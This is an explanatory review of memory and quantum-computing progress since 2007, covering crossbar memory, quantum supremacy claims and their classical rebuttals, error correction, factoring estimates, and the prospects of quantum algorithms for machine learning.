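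Intel and Micron announced a crossbar memory called 3D XPoint in 2015, claiming that it was up to 1,000 times as fast as flash and ten times as dense as DRAM. It stored bits in a phase-change material, with a second component at each crossing to stop current from taking the wrong path. Intel began selling it in 2017 under the name Optane. The memory worked well and could be mass-produced, but it failed commercially because it cost much more than flash and was slower than DRAM, and too few customers needed something in between. Micron withdrew in 2021, and Intel followed in 2022, writing off $559 million of inventory.

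Heath's 2007 forecast was right in one sense, because Intel was making a crossbar memory in 2020. His density forecast is easier to check. The table compares the rotaxane crossbar with the commercial memory that was projected to match it by 2020.

| Memory | Bits per square centimetre |
|---|---|
| Rotaxane crossbar, 2007, counting every crossing | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Rotaxane crossbar, 2007, at the tested rate of usable bits | 3 × 10⁹ |
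| 3D XPoint, 2017 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| DRAM, about 2020 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Flash with 128 layers, 2020 | 7 to 8 × 10¹¹ |

DRAM, which the team had used for its comparison, reached less than a third of the predicted density. The commercial figures include the control circuits around the cells, while the rotaxane figure does not. But even without those circuits, a DRAM cell of about 2020 took up roughly 0.002 square micrometres, nearly twice the area of a molecular crossing. DRAM cells had shrunk about twentyfold in 13 years, or by half every three years.

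Flash memory passed the target around 2014, six years early, without cells of molecular size. By then, manufacturers had stopped trying to shrink flat flash cells and begun stacking cells vertically. They deposit dozens of alternating layers, etch deep holes through the whole stack and line each hole with material that stores charge. Every layer adds a cell around each hole, and one set of holes serves all the layers, so the cost rises much more slowly than the capacity. Most cells also store three bits each, as one of eight levels of charge. In a 128-layer chip, each cell takes up about 0.05 square micrometres of its layer, more than a DRAM cell occupied in 2007.

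Jonathan Green, one of the 2007 paper's lead authors, said in Caltech's announcement that a molecular crossbar could reach nearly 10¹² bits per square centimetre, beyond which "you begin to run out of molecules". In 2022 Micron began selling flash with 232 layers and about 1.5 × 10¹² bits per square centimetre.

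## Quantum computers since 2007

By late 2026 the most accurate quantum computers had about a hundred qubits, compared with a dozen or so in the largest machines of 2006. Their gate errors were close to one in a thousand, and error correction was making protected qubits much more reliable than unprotected ones. This kind of progress came far later than hoped for in the 2004 roadmap. Several well-publicised claims that quantum computers had overtaken ordinary ones turned out to be premature.

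### The roadmap's goals

The Experts Panel's goal for 2007 required a machine to correct a logical qubit repeatedly and transfer its state to another set of qubits. In 2011 a group at Innsbruck corrected a logical qubit made of three ions up to three times, but its code handled only one kind of error. Honeywell's ten-qubit ion computer handled both kinds in 2021, with seven ions holding the logical qubit and three acting as helpers. It worked out its corrections while the program was running. In 2024 the same team, by then part of Quantinuum, moved a logical qubit from one block of seven ions to another with a fidelity of about 97.5 per cent. The goal was therefore met 14 years late, or 17 if the transfer has to use a code that corrects errors.

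The goal for 2012 was a code with more than one level of encoding, on about fifty qubits. Google had a 53-qubit chip by 2019, but by then most groups working with superconducting circuits preferred the surface code, which corrects more errors as it is made larger and doesn't nest one code inside another. A surface code of distance d uses d² data qubits and d² − 1 helper qubits, and can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors at once. The closest equivalent to the 2012 goal came eleven years late, in 2023, when Google reported that a distance-5 code, which uses 49 qubits, had an error of 2.91 per cent per round of correction, only slightly below the 3.03 per cent of a distance-3 code.

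### D-Wave and quantum annealing

In February 2007 the Canadian start-up D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit processor to an audience at the Computer History Museum in California, over a link to its laboratory near Vancouver. The processor searched for similar molecules, worked out a seating plan and solved a Sudoku. It had more qubits than the record-holding molecule of 2006, but it was an annealer, which does not run a sequence of gates and can't run Shor's algorithm in the usual way.

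An annealer looks for the arrangement of its qubits that has the lowest energy. Each qubit ends up with a value s of +1 or −1, and the energy is

E = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the user chooses the numbers h and J to represent a problem. Take three qubits with every h set to 0 and every J set to 1. Each pair lowers the energy by having opposite values, but three qubits with only two possible values can't all differ. The energy is 3 if all three agree and −1 otherwise, so six of the eight arrangements are equally good. With thousands of qubits and many conflicting pairs, finding the best arrangement can be extremely hard.

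The machine starts with a strong field that puts every qubit into an equal combination of +1 and −1. It then slowly weakens the field and strengthens the terms that represent the problem. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they stay in the lowest-energy state and give the right answer at the end. For hard problems, this may take exponentially long. Simulated annealing, an older method for ordinary computers, makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end. A quantum annealer can also tunnel through the barrier around it, which helps most when the barrier is tall and thin. Theory did not settle whether tunneling would make the annealer faster in practice, so researchers had to test it.

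In 2013 Catherine McGeoch and Cong Wang found that a D-Wave processor with 439 working qubits solved one kind of problem about 3,600 times as fast as a leading commercial program. But that program was built for general use, and programmers soon wrote code for D-Wave's layout that made an ordinary computer competitive. In a fairer test in 2014, a team including Matthias Troyer of ETH Zurich compared a 503-qubit processor with well-optimised classical code on random problems and found no evidence of a quantum speedup. In 2015 Google reported a 100-million-fold advantage over simulated annealing on a single processor core, using problems designed to have tall, thin barriers. The researchers acknowledged that other classical methods could solve the same problems faster.

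D-Wave made its strongest claim in 2025, when it said that its machine had simulated in minutes how magnetic materials change, and that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to do the same. Groups at the Flatiron Institute in New York and EPFL in Switzerland then simulated some of the same systems on ordinary computers, and D-Wave replied that they had not covered the largest and hardest cases. Simulating quantum physics is a much more promising use for these machines than scheduling or seating plans, because the annealer is the same kind of system as the one being studied.

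### Google's 10,000 years

In 2019, Google tested Sycamore, a gate-based chip with 53 qubits. Sycamore ran circuits of randomly chosen gates and measured the result a million times, which took 200 seconds. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task.

The output of such a circuit looks random, but interference makes some strings of bits more likely than others. To score a set of n-bit outputs, researchers calculate the probability p(x) that a perfect machine would give each one, take the average and work out

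score = 2ⁿ × average p(x) − 1.

Uniform guessing scores about 0 and a perfect machine about 1. Google's machine scored about 0.002 on its hardest circuits, as if one output in 500 came from a perfect machine and the rest were guesses. Google extrapolated this figure from easier circuits because nobody could calculate the output probabilities for the hardest ones.

The estimate of 10,000 years applied to one classical method, and better ones soon appeared. IBM estimated two and a half days on a supercomputer. The review *Quantum Technologies* (2026) lists a simulation that took 304 seconds on 41.9 million processor cores in China, and another that took 15 hours on 512 GPUs and produced samples with nearly twice the fidelity of Google's. Researchers eventually generated better samples in less time than Sycamore had taken. Sergio Boixo of Google, quoted in Pezzone's *Chinese scientists challenge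 Google's previous quantum supremacy claims with GPUs*, said the 2019 paper had predicted that classical methods would improve, but he doubted they could keep up with quantum hardware.

Later experiments give him some support. In December 2024 Google said that its Willow chip had taken less than five minutes to complete a task of this kind that would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. By 2026 outsiders could run similar tests over the internet. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports that 61 qubits of a publicly available IBM chip produced a million samples in 19 seconds. According to Techno-Science's *A calculation that would take a century completed in just 19 seconds*, the Frontier supercomputer would need about 110 years with the classical method studied. The paper warns that simulation methods keep getting faster.

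### IBM's claim and two simulations

In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes. They said it was beyond the practical reach of classical computers, and IBM's research director said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era".

The experiment tried to solve the problem that nobody can check the output of a random circuit too hard to simulate. It relied on the difference between Clifford gates and T gates. Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard and CNOT gates, can create a lot of entanglement, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. A T gate multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), and adding many T gates generally makes a circuit hard to simulate.

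IBM's team first ran a Clifford circuit, whose accuracy it could measure directly. It used helper qubits to check for errors and kept only the runs in which the checks detected none. The team then added 468 T gates, but only where they would not affect the checks, so that the accuracy measured for the easier Clifford circuit would still apply, with a small allowance, to the harder one.

The term "logical qubits" therefore meant less here than in most work on error correction, because the 70 qubits shared 27 helper qubits and the checks detected errors without correcting them. In a later version of the experiment, about one run in 2,600 passed the checks. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the size of the circuit, so this method can't support very long computations.

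Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) overturned the claim within weeks. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, they reported calculating the exact probability of each of the 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes on 256 H100 GPUs. They laid the circuit out as a grid, with the qubits along one side and time along the other, and worked across it from the first qubit to the last. A direct simulation would instead have to follow 2⁷⁰ amplitudes from the start of the circuit to the end. Because the circuit was only 70 layers deep, their largest table had 2³⁵ entries, or about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight H100s. The T gates did not affect the amount of computation required.

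Calculating the probabilities of known outputs is a different task from producing new ones. Manabe and colleagues estimated that the same GPUs would take 10.6 minutes to produce samples of the same quality, compared with 16.1 minutes for the quantum computer.

IBM's team responded by joining the ends of the line of qubits into a ring, which blocks that shortcut. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised experiment, which used 64 qubits and 314 T gates, produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes with a fidelity of at least 0.349. The three researchers who had simulated the first version joined as co-authors and judged that their method could not simulate the new circuit.

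In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (November 2026), Qiu, Qing and colleagues simulated the same experiment with a different method on just eight GPUs. They produced the same number of samples in 864 seconds, six seconds less than the quantum computer, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. They found that the checks that made the experiment verifiable also made it easier to simulate. A T gate can be placed only where the checks would not detect it, and good checks detect almost everything in the early part of a circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little to the computation needed for the simulation.

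Qiu and colleagues don't claim that every verifiable experiment has this weakness. For a related circuit without T gates, their method would need about a thousand times as much memory at 90 qubits as at 70, so a moderately larger quantum computer could outperform it again. Martiel and colleagues had expected better simulations of their circuit, and their way of certifying a result remains useful. But sampling random-looking strings has little practical value in itself, and the revised experiment produced only about 100 bits a second.

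### Error correction below the threshold

Google's other result of 2024 matters more for building a useful computer. For surface codes and similar designs, the error per round of correction is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p_th the threshold and d the distance. Each increase of 2 in the distance divides the error by the same factor, p_th/p, which engineers call Λ (lambda). In the 2023 experiment Λ was about 1.04. On Willow it was 2.14, and the error at distance 7, which took 101 qubits, was 0.143 per cent per round. The logical qubit kept its state 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Larger codes were now clearly better, as the threshold theorem had promised. The University of Science and Technology of China reached the same stage in 2025 with a Λ of about 1.4, and has also demonstrated logical gates.

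Quantinuum then achieved a much larger factor with Helios, a computer that uses 98 barium ions as qubits. According to Live Science's *'This is easily the most powerful quantum computer on Earth'*, the company said at the machine's launch in November 2025 that it had encoded 48 logical qubits, using about two physical qubits for each. The number of logical qubits is not very informative without their error rate, and lower error rates usually require more physical qubits. In September 2026, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* reported that a code using ten physical qubits per logical qubit had an error of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per round.

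Lavasani, Reed and colleagues went further in October. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), they stored single logical qubits in colour codes, which arrange the physical qubits in a triangle. Each run lasted 20 rounds.

| Distance | Data qubits | Qubits including helpers | Runs | Failures | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
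| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The lowest error rate is five errors per million rounds. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives Google's best comparable result as 772 per million and notes that the new study had not yet been peer reviewed.

Part of the improvement came from reducing leakage, in which an ion slips out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1. A barium ion has six other levels close to those two, and an ion that slips into one of them can disrupt gates on neighbouring ions. Quantinuum's team used laser pulses to push such ions back. Each cycle of pulses returned nearly half of them, and three cycles reduced leakage 6.5-fold. At distance 5, this cut the logical error rate by a factor of eight.

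Fitting all three distances gives a Λ of 12, but this figure is uncertain because the distance-7 result depends on only three failures. The error fell by a factor of about 14 in the first step and 8 in the second, and with so few failures that difference could easily be chance.

Storing a qubit is also easier than computing with it. For operations on two logical qubits at distance 5, Lavasani and colleagues measured an error of 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is about twice the error per round of storage at that distance but about 14 times lower than the error for the same operations without encoding. They couldn't test distance 7 because two blocks of that size would need 146 qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), called the result impressive but said it remained to be seen whether errors would stay as low in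 more complex operations.

Helios is also slow. Its neural-network decoders, which infer errors from the checks, need up to half a millisecond per round on an H100. The team says this is about ten times faster than the ions can supply data, so a round must take several milliseconds. At five milliseconds per round, a billion rounds would take 58 days, compared with 18 minutes on Willow, whose rounds take 1.1 microseconds.

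### Projecting to a larger machine

Quantinuum expects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion. The estimate is easy to reproduce. A colour code of distance d has

(3d² + 1)/4

data qubits. Going from distance 7 to distance 19 takes six steps, and 12⁶ is about 3 million. The error falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻¹², close to the target. Each logical qubit then needs 271 data qubits, so 100 of them need about 27,000.

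This calculation leaves out the helpers. The experiments used nearly one helper for each data qubit, and at that ratio the total would rise to about 54,000. A larger machine could share helpers between logical qubits, but its rounds would then take longer.

According to Live Science, the company estimates that an equivalent superconducting computer would need around 900,000 qubits. Google's 2024 figures give a similar number. With a Λ of 2.14, lowering the error rate from 0.143 per cent to one in a trillion takes 28 steps. This requires a surface code of distance 63, which uses 7,937 qubits per logical qubit, or about 800,000 for 100 logical qubits. Since this total includes helper qubits, ions seem to have about a fifteenfold advantage in qubit numbers, instead of the thirtyfold advantage in the company's comparison.

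The larger uncertainty is whether Λ will stay at 12. If it were 8, about what the faster neural-network decoders achieved, six steps would lower the error rate only to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Rare events that hit many qubits at once could also limit how far larger codes can reduce errors. On Willow, Google tested a simpler code that protects against only one kind of error, and found a burst of errors about once an hour, or once in 3 billion rounds. An error rate of one in a trillion would require such bursts to be about 300 times rarer. Ions may not have the same bursts, but 29,000 runs of 20 rounds are far too few to reveal events that rare.

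Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the study, was more cautious in Quantinuum's press release (2026), saying that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough for useful computation with "less than a million physical qubits". Quantinuum plans to make its next major machine, Apollo, available by 2029.

### Magic states

The logical operations on Helios were all Clifford operations, so an ordinary computer could have simulated them. A useful quantum computer also needs T gates or an equivalent, but no error-correcting code can protect every type of gate by applying the gate to each physical qubit separately. The usual solution is to prepare a qubit in a special "magic" state, check it thoroughly, and use it up to perform one T gate. As in Knill's 2005 scheme, the machine can discard states that fail the check before it needs them.

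Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025), in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, tested an efficient way of doing this on Willow:

1. They put one physical qubit into the magic state and spread it over seven qubits. At this stage the error was about 0.44 per cent.
2. They measured a property that has the value +1 for the magic state and −1 for its opposite, then ran the circuit in reverse to measure it again and expose faults.
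3. They discarded every attempt in which any check failed, which left 8 per cent.
4. In a further experiment, they moved the state into a larger code that could protect it until a gate needed it.

The surviving states had an error of about 1 in 10,000, roughly 40 times lower than without the second step. In November 2026 Liao, Schutzman and colleagues reduced the error to 2 in 100,000 on an IBM chip and kept 25 per cent of attempts (*Magic state cultivation with lattice-surgery escape on superconducting hardware*). They attributed much of the improvement to newer hardware.

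Liao and colleagues had more trouble storing the magic state, which has to last until the computer can use it. After they moved it into a larger code, it picked up an error of about 0.14 per cent in each round, 70 times the error it had started with, even though they kept only 11 per cent of attempts.

According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, breaking a common form of encryption requires magic states with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰, while some physics simulations could tolerate 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. A further procedure, distillation, can reduce errors to these levels. The standard version turns 15 states with error p into one with an error of about 35p³. For p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ that is 3 × 10⁻¹³, but only if the logical gates used for distillation are nearly perfect. Engineers therefore need to combine Helios's low storage errors with good magic states, and to decode errors while the program runs.

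### Fewer qubits for factoring

Without any new hardware, theorists have greatly reduced the estimated number of qubits needed for factoring. The standard target is RSA-2048, an encryption system that uses a 2,048-bit number. A 2012 design by Austin Fowler and colleagues implied that factoring such a number would take about a billion physical qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå lowered the figure to 20 million, with a running time of eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced it to less than a million, assuming, as in the 2019 estimate, that one gate in a thousand fails.

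Gidney's 2025 design does the arithmetic approximately and in smaller pieces, which reduces the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. It also packs idle qubits more tightly and uses the cultivation method that Rosenfeld and colleagues later tested. But it takes about five days. The 2019 design uses 160 million qubit-hours and the new one a little over 100 million, so most of the saving in qubits comes from running the machine for longer.

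The estimates kept falling in 2026. In February, the start-up Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits. Its codes store several logical qubits in one block but need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a flat chip. In October, circuits redesigned by an AI model lowered the requirements again.

Between 2012 and early 2026 the estimate fell by a factor of about 10,000, faster than the number of good qubits rose. Better algorithms and codes have therefore brought factoring closer than hardware alone would have. But Iceberg's design would still need about 1,000 times as many qubits as Helios has, and it assumes a round of error correction every microsecond.

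## What quantum algorithms can do for machine learning

A quantum computer can help AI only if it has an algorithm for some part of the computation AI requires and that algorithm saves enough steps to make up for the machine's slowness. Its algorithm for fast factoring doesn't help, because neural networks don't need to factor numbers.

### Grover's search and its break-even time

Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps, applies to the widest range of problems. In machine learning, the items could be possible settings for a model, and the check on each item could test whether that setting brings the error below a target. The check has to run as a quantum circuit so that it can act on a superposition of all the items.

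Each round of the algorithm rotates the machine's state by a fixed angle. If sin θ = 1/√N, the right item's amplitude after k rounds is

sin((2k + 1)θ).

For four items, θ is 30 degrees, so one round is enough. For a million items, the machine has to stop after 785 rounds, because another 785 would bring the amplitude back almost to zero.

A 1997 proof showed that no quantum algorithm can find one item among N in far fewer than √N checks. The proof relies on the fact that checking N items at once gives each an amplitude of only about 1/√N, so it takes about √N checks before the right item can noticeably affect the result.

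Suppose a classical machine makes r_c checks a second and a quantum machine makes r_q. Searching N items takes the classical machine about N/r_c seconds and the quantum machine about √N/r_q. These times are equal when √N = r_c/r_q, and both are then

T = r_c / r_q².

The quantum computer is faster only on searches that take longer than T. T rises by 23 per cent if the estimate includes Grover's factor of π/4 and the fact that a classical search checks only half the list on average. Because r_q is squared, a quantum computer that is ten times slower breaks even only on a search that lasts a hundred times longer.

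In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated how long a computation must run before a quadratic speedup makes a quantum computer faster than a classical one. In their most favourable case, each check takes only 100 steps. An error-corrected quantum computer would need about 170 microseconds for each Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. A check would therefore take 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on one classical processor core. The break-even time is 2.4 hours against one core and about 100 days against a thousand. The researchers called many of their assumptions "overly optimistic towards the quantum computer" and still thought the prospects for quadratic speedups poor.

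In 2023 Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer compared a single Nvidia A100 GPU with a hypothetical quantum computer that had 10,000 logical qubits and took 10 microseconds per gate. They estimated that the quantum computer would perform roughly 10,000 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the GPU would perform about 200 trillion. If each check took a single operation, the quantum computer would break even with the GPU after 23 days. If each check took 1,000 operations, both machines would make 1,000 times fewer checks a second, and the quantum computer would break even after 63 years.

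Larger speedups do much better. If the quantum computer needs only the kth root of N steps, the break-even time is

T = (1/r_q) × (r_c/r_q)^(1/(k − 1)).

| Speedup | Quantum steps | Babbush's best case | Hoefler's machines, 1,000 operations per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | N^(1/2) | 2.4 hours | 63 years |
| Cubic | N^(1/3) | 12 seconds | 4 hours |
| Quartic | N^(1/4) | 1.4 seconds | 5 minutes |

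But few known algorithms are in the lower rows. Microsoft (2020) reported a proof that a quartic speedup is the most any quantum algorithm can achieve on unstructured problems, and theorists had to construct artificial problems to reach it. The general-purpose tools for search and estimating averages give a quadratic speedup. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), which studies a calculation banks use to price the risk that a trading partner will default, reaches the same conclusion as Babbush's team, although its more efficient circuits made the outlook less pessimistic.

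Quantum designs have since become faster. Craig Gidney's 2025 plan for factoring would perform about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in five days, or 15,000 a second. That rate would reduce Babbush's 2.4 hours to 22 minutes, but the design needs nearly a million physical qubits. Better circuits also help. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that its model Claude had reduced the computation needed for the most demanding step of one optimisation algorithm by a factor of about 12. If the computation for a whole check fell by a factor of 12, the break-even time would fall by a factor of 144.

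Trapped ions have the lowest error rates, but they are at a large disadvantage here because their clock speeds are orders of magnitude slower than those of superconducting chips (Quantum Frontiers, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, 2025). With error-correction rounds of 5 milliseconds instead of Willow's 1.1 microseconds, an otherwise identical ion computer would take about 20 million times as long to break even.

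IBM wants its planned Starling computer, for example, to have 200 logical qubits by 2029 and to run 100 million operations, according to Exame's *O que a computação quântica vai mudar na IA* (2026). If each check takes 1,000 operations, Starling could complete 100,000 rounds of Grover's algorithm, enough to search 16 billion items. A single A100 GPU could check all of them in less than a tenth of a second.

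Splitting a search across more machines shrinks the quantum advantage. A hundred classical computers can divide a list between them and finish 100 times as fast, but a hundred quantum computers finish only 10 times as fast, because the number of steps each one needs scales with the square root of its share of the list.

### Solving linear equations

An exponential speedup could overcome even these differences in speed. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published HHL, a quantum algorithm with such a speedup for linear equations, which people solve whenever they fit a straight line to data. HHL finds x in the equation Ax = b, where A is a known N-by-N matrix and b is a known list of N numbers.

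HHL stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum state, so it needs only log₂N qubits to hold N numbers. For example, the matrix could have rows (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), and b could be (1, 0). Multiplying the list (1, 1) by this matrix leaves it unchanged, and multiplying (1, −1) halves it. Lists that keep their direction are eigenvectors of the matrix, and the factors 1 and 1/2 are their eigenvalues.

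1. The computer prepares b, which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).
2. It writes the eigenvalue λ of each part into a second register, using the quantum Fourier transform from Shor's algorithm.
3. It rotates a helper qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1/λ. This doubles the second part relative to the first.
4. It reverses step 2 and measures the helper. If the result is 1, which happens five times in eight here, the remaining qubits hold a state proportional to (3/2, −1/2). This is the solution x.

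The running time grows roughly as

log(N) × s²κ²/ε,

where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row, κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the permitted error. Classical methods take a time at least proportional to N. For a trillion equations log₂N is only 40, so the potential saving is enormous.

Aaronson's 2015 article *Read the Fine Print* set out the conditions, one of which is that κ must be small. If κ is a million, κ² is a trillion, which cancels the saving in the example. Later algorithms reduced the factor from κ² to about κ, but Harrow and his colleagues gave strong evidence that it can't fall much further.

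Reading the answer is also difficult. Measuring the state in the example gives "first entry" 90 per cent of the time and "second entry" 10 per cent. It never returns the numbers 3/2 and −1/2, and recovering all N entries would take at least N runs. HHL therefore suits questions with a short answer, such as whether one weighted sum of the entries exceeds another, but training a neural network requires all the weights.

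The biggest obstacle is usually loading the data. Encoding an arbitrary list of N numbers takes about N steps, which uses up the time the algorithm was supposed to save. The hypothetical machine described by Hoefler and his colleagues could take in at most one bit per qubit every 10 microseconds, or a billion bits a second in total. An H100 reads its memory about 27,000 times as fast. Hoefler's group concluded that quantum computers would suit problems with a little data and a lot of computation, but training a language model requires a lot of both.

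Theorists often assume a quantum memory, or QRAM, that can look up many entries in superposition, but nobody has built a large one. Each look-up would involve hardware for all N entries, and Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew argued in 2023 that this much hardware, used as a parallel classical computer, could often do the task just as quickly. Grover's algorithm also depends on QRAM when it searches stored data. Without QRAM, each look-up takes about N gates, so the algorithm's √N look-ups take about N^(3/2) gates, more than reading the whole list would take.

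HHL is still a real advance. Its inventors proved that linear equations of this type can encode any quantum computation, so no classical algorithm can match HHL in every case unless classical computers can do everything quantum computers can. Researchers disagree about whether useful data ever meet HHL's conditions.

Neural networks pose a further difficulty because they are not linear. A network made only of matrix multiplications would reduce to a single matrix, so each unit also applies a nonlinear function to its total. In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a way to turn the training of some networks into a very large set of linear equations. The method requires small training steps, networks in which most weights are zero, and a training process that quickly damps out disturbances. It also needs a far more reliable quantum computer than any that exists.

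### Tang's classical answer

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash identified product recommendation as a task that seemed to meet all the conditions. A shop has a table of customers and products, most of it blank. If customers' tastes are mixtures of a few basic patterns, the table has approximately low rank, meaning that a few rows can nearly describe all of it. The shop needs only one good product for each customer, so a single measurement is enough. The quantum algorithm's running time grew with the logarithm of the table's size.

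Scott Aaronson suggested that Ewin Tang, an undergraduate he advised at the University of Texas, try to prove that no classical algorithm could match Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm for making recommendations. In 2018 she found a classical algorithm that did.

Tang's method uses the same tree from which the quantum algorithm loads its data. The tree stores the squares of the entries and their sums. For the list (1, 2, 2, 4), the squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16. The next level of the tree holds 5 and 20, and the top holds 25. An ordinary computer can use this tree to choose entries at random. Starting at the top, it takes the right-hand branch with probability 20/25 and then the last entry with probability 16/20, so it picks the 4 with probability 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to (1, 2, 2, 4) would give the same odds.

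Tang's algorithm samples a few informative rows and columns in this way, works out the main patterns from them, and then samples a product from the customer's reconstructed row. Its running time also grows with the logarithm of the table's size. Within about two years, Tang and others found similar algorithms for several standard methods of analysing low-rank data, including some forms of regression.

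These algorithms removed the exponential quantum advantage, but a smaller one may remain. The running time of Tang's original version grew as a very high power of the rank. When Juan Miguel Arrazola and colleagues tested such algorithms, they found them practical only for matrices with a very low rank and a small κ. The algorithms also don't remove HHL's advantage for sparse matrices of high rank. But they showed that a fair comparison has to give the classical computer the same convenient access to data as the quantum one.

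### Circuits that learn

Other researchers have tried to train quantum circuits directly. Some of the gates in such a circuit rotate qubits by adjustable angles, which serve as the weights. An ordinary computer runs the circuit many times, averages the measurements, compares the result with the data and changes the angles.

In the simplest case, the circuit has one qubit that starts as 0 and rotates by an angle θ. Count a measured 0 as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, and the average result is

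f(θ) = cos θ.

To find out how the result depends on the angle, the computer runs the circuit at two other angles and calculates

f′(θ) = [f(θ + π/2) − f(θ − π/2)] / 2,

which is exactly −sin θ. The formula works for common gates in larger circuits too, but it gives the slope for one angle at a time. A circuit with a million angles needs two million settings for a single training step, and many runs at each. A conventional neural network gets the slopes for all its weights from one backward pass.

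A bigger problem appears as circuits grow. Rotate n separate qubits by angles θ₁ to θ_n and multiply their results together. The average is now cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θ_n. The slope for the first angle replaces cos θ₁ with −sin θ₁. Over random angles, the average square of a sine or a cosine is 1/2, so the average square of the slope is

(1/2)ⁿ.

For 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Distinguishing the slope for one angle from random variation takes about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google proved that the same exponential flattening affects a broad class of randomly initialised circuits. Researchers call these flat regions barren plateaus.

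This example is easy to fix by looking at the qubits one by one instead of multiplying their results. Shallower circuits and better starting angles can help with harder cases. But in a paper that first appeared in 2023, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that the usual remedies work by confining the circuit to a small part of the space of possible states. An ordinary computer can often simulate that part, sometimes after collecting a limited amount of data from a quantum device. They didn't prove that this always holds, so a circuit could still be both trainable and hard to simulate.

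In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld compared the accuracy of 12 popular quantum models with that of standard classical models on 160 data sets, using simulations without noise. The classical models generally did better without special tuning. Removing entanglement from a quantum model often left it just as accurate or improved it, so quantum effects apparently contributed little to what these models learned. All three researchers worked for Xanadu, a quantum computing company with no obvious interest in a negative result. The test covered only problems small enough for an ordinary computer to simulate, so it is weaker evidence about machines too large to simulate.

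### Learning from quantum data

The best evidence for quantum learning comes from experiments in which the data are quantum states. Some properties of a qubit are incompatible, so measuring one, called Z, destroys information about another, called X. But a computer with two copies of the qubit can compare both their Z properties and their X properties in one joint measurement, because the two comparisons are compatible.

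A state of n qubits has 4ⁿ properties of this kind. A computer that stores two copies of the state at a time and measures them together can estimate the strength of every property from a number of copies roughly proportional to n, whereas one that must measure each copy separately may need exponentially many. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues demonstrated this advantage in 2022 with up to 40 qubits of a Google processor. In 2025 a group led by the Technical University of Denmark used entangled light to learn the noise in an optical system in 15 minutes, and estimated that the same task would take 20 million years without entanglement. Such methods could help physicists analyse sensors and materials, but they work on quantum states, and text and images are classical data.

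Claims about ordinary data have been less convincing. In September 2025 IBM and the bank HSBC reported that processing bond-trading data with a quantum computer had made predictions up to 34 per cent better at telling whether a trade would go through. The improvement disappeared when the researchers simulated the same circuits without the hardware's noise. The most natural explanation is that noise happened to help the prediction, and an ordinary computer can easily add noise. Aaronson dismissed the claim on his blog.

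In 2026, Haimeng Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google and elsewhere made a more serious proposal, which they claimed needs exponentially less memory. Their quantum computer receives one data point at a time, uses it to rotate its qubits slightly, and discards it. After many points, the combined rotations act like a look-up in the whole data set, so the method needs no QRAM. In simulated tests on film reviews and measurements of gene activity, it needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. This solves part of the loading problem, but the machine still has to take in a great many data points one by one, and using less memory doesn't make the computation faster.

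A team led by Román Orús of Multiverse Computing has also connected a quantum computer to a language model (Parker, 2026, *Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit*). The team added a quantum module with about 6,000 parameters, run on a 156-qubit IBM machine, to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The module reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by 1.4 per cent. This means that the probability the model gave the correct token rose by about 1.4 per cent on a typical token, for example from 20 to 20.3 per cent.

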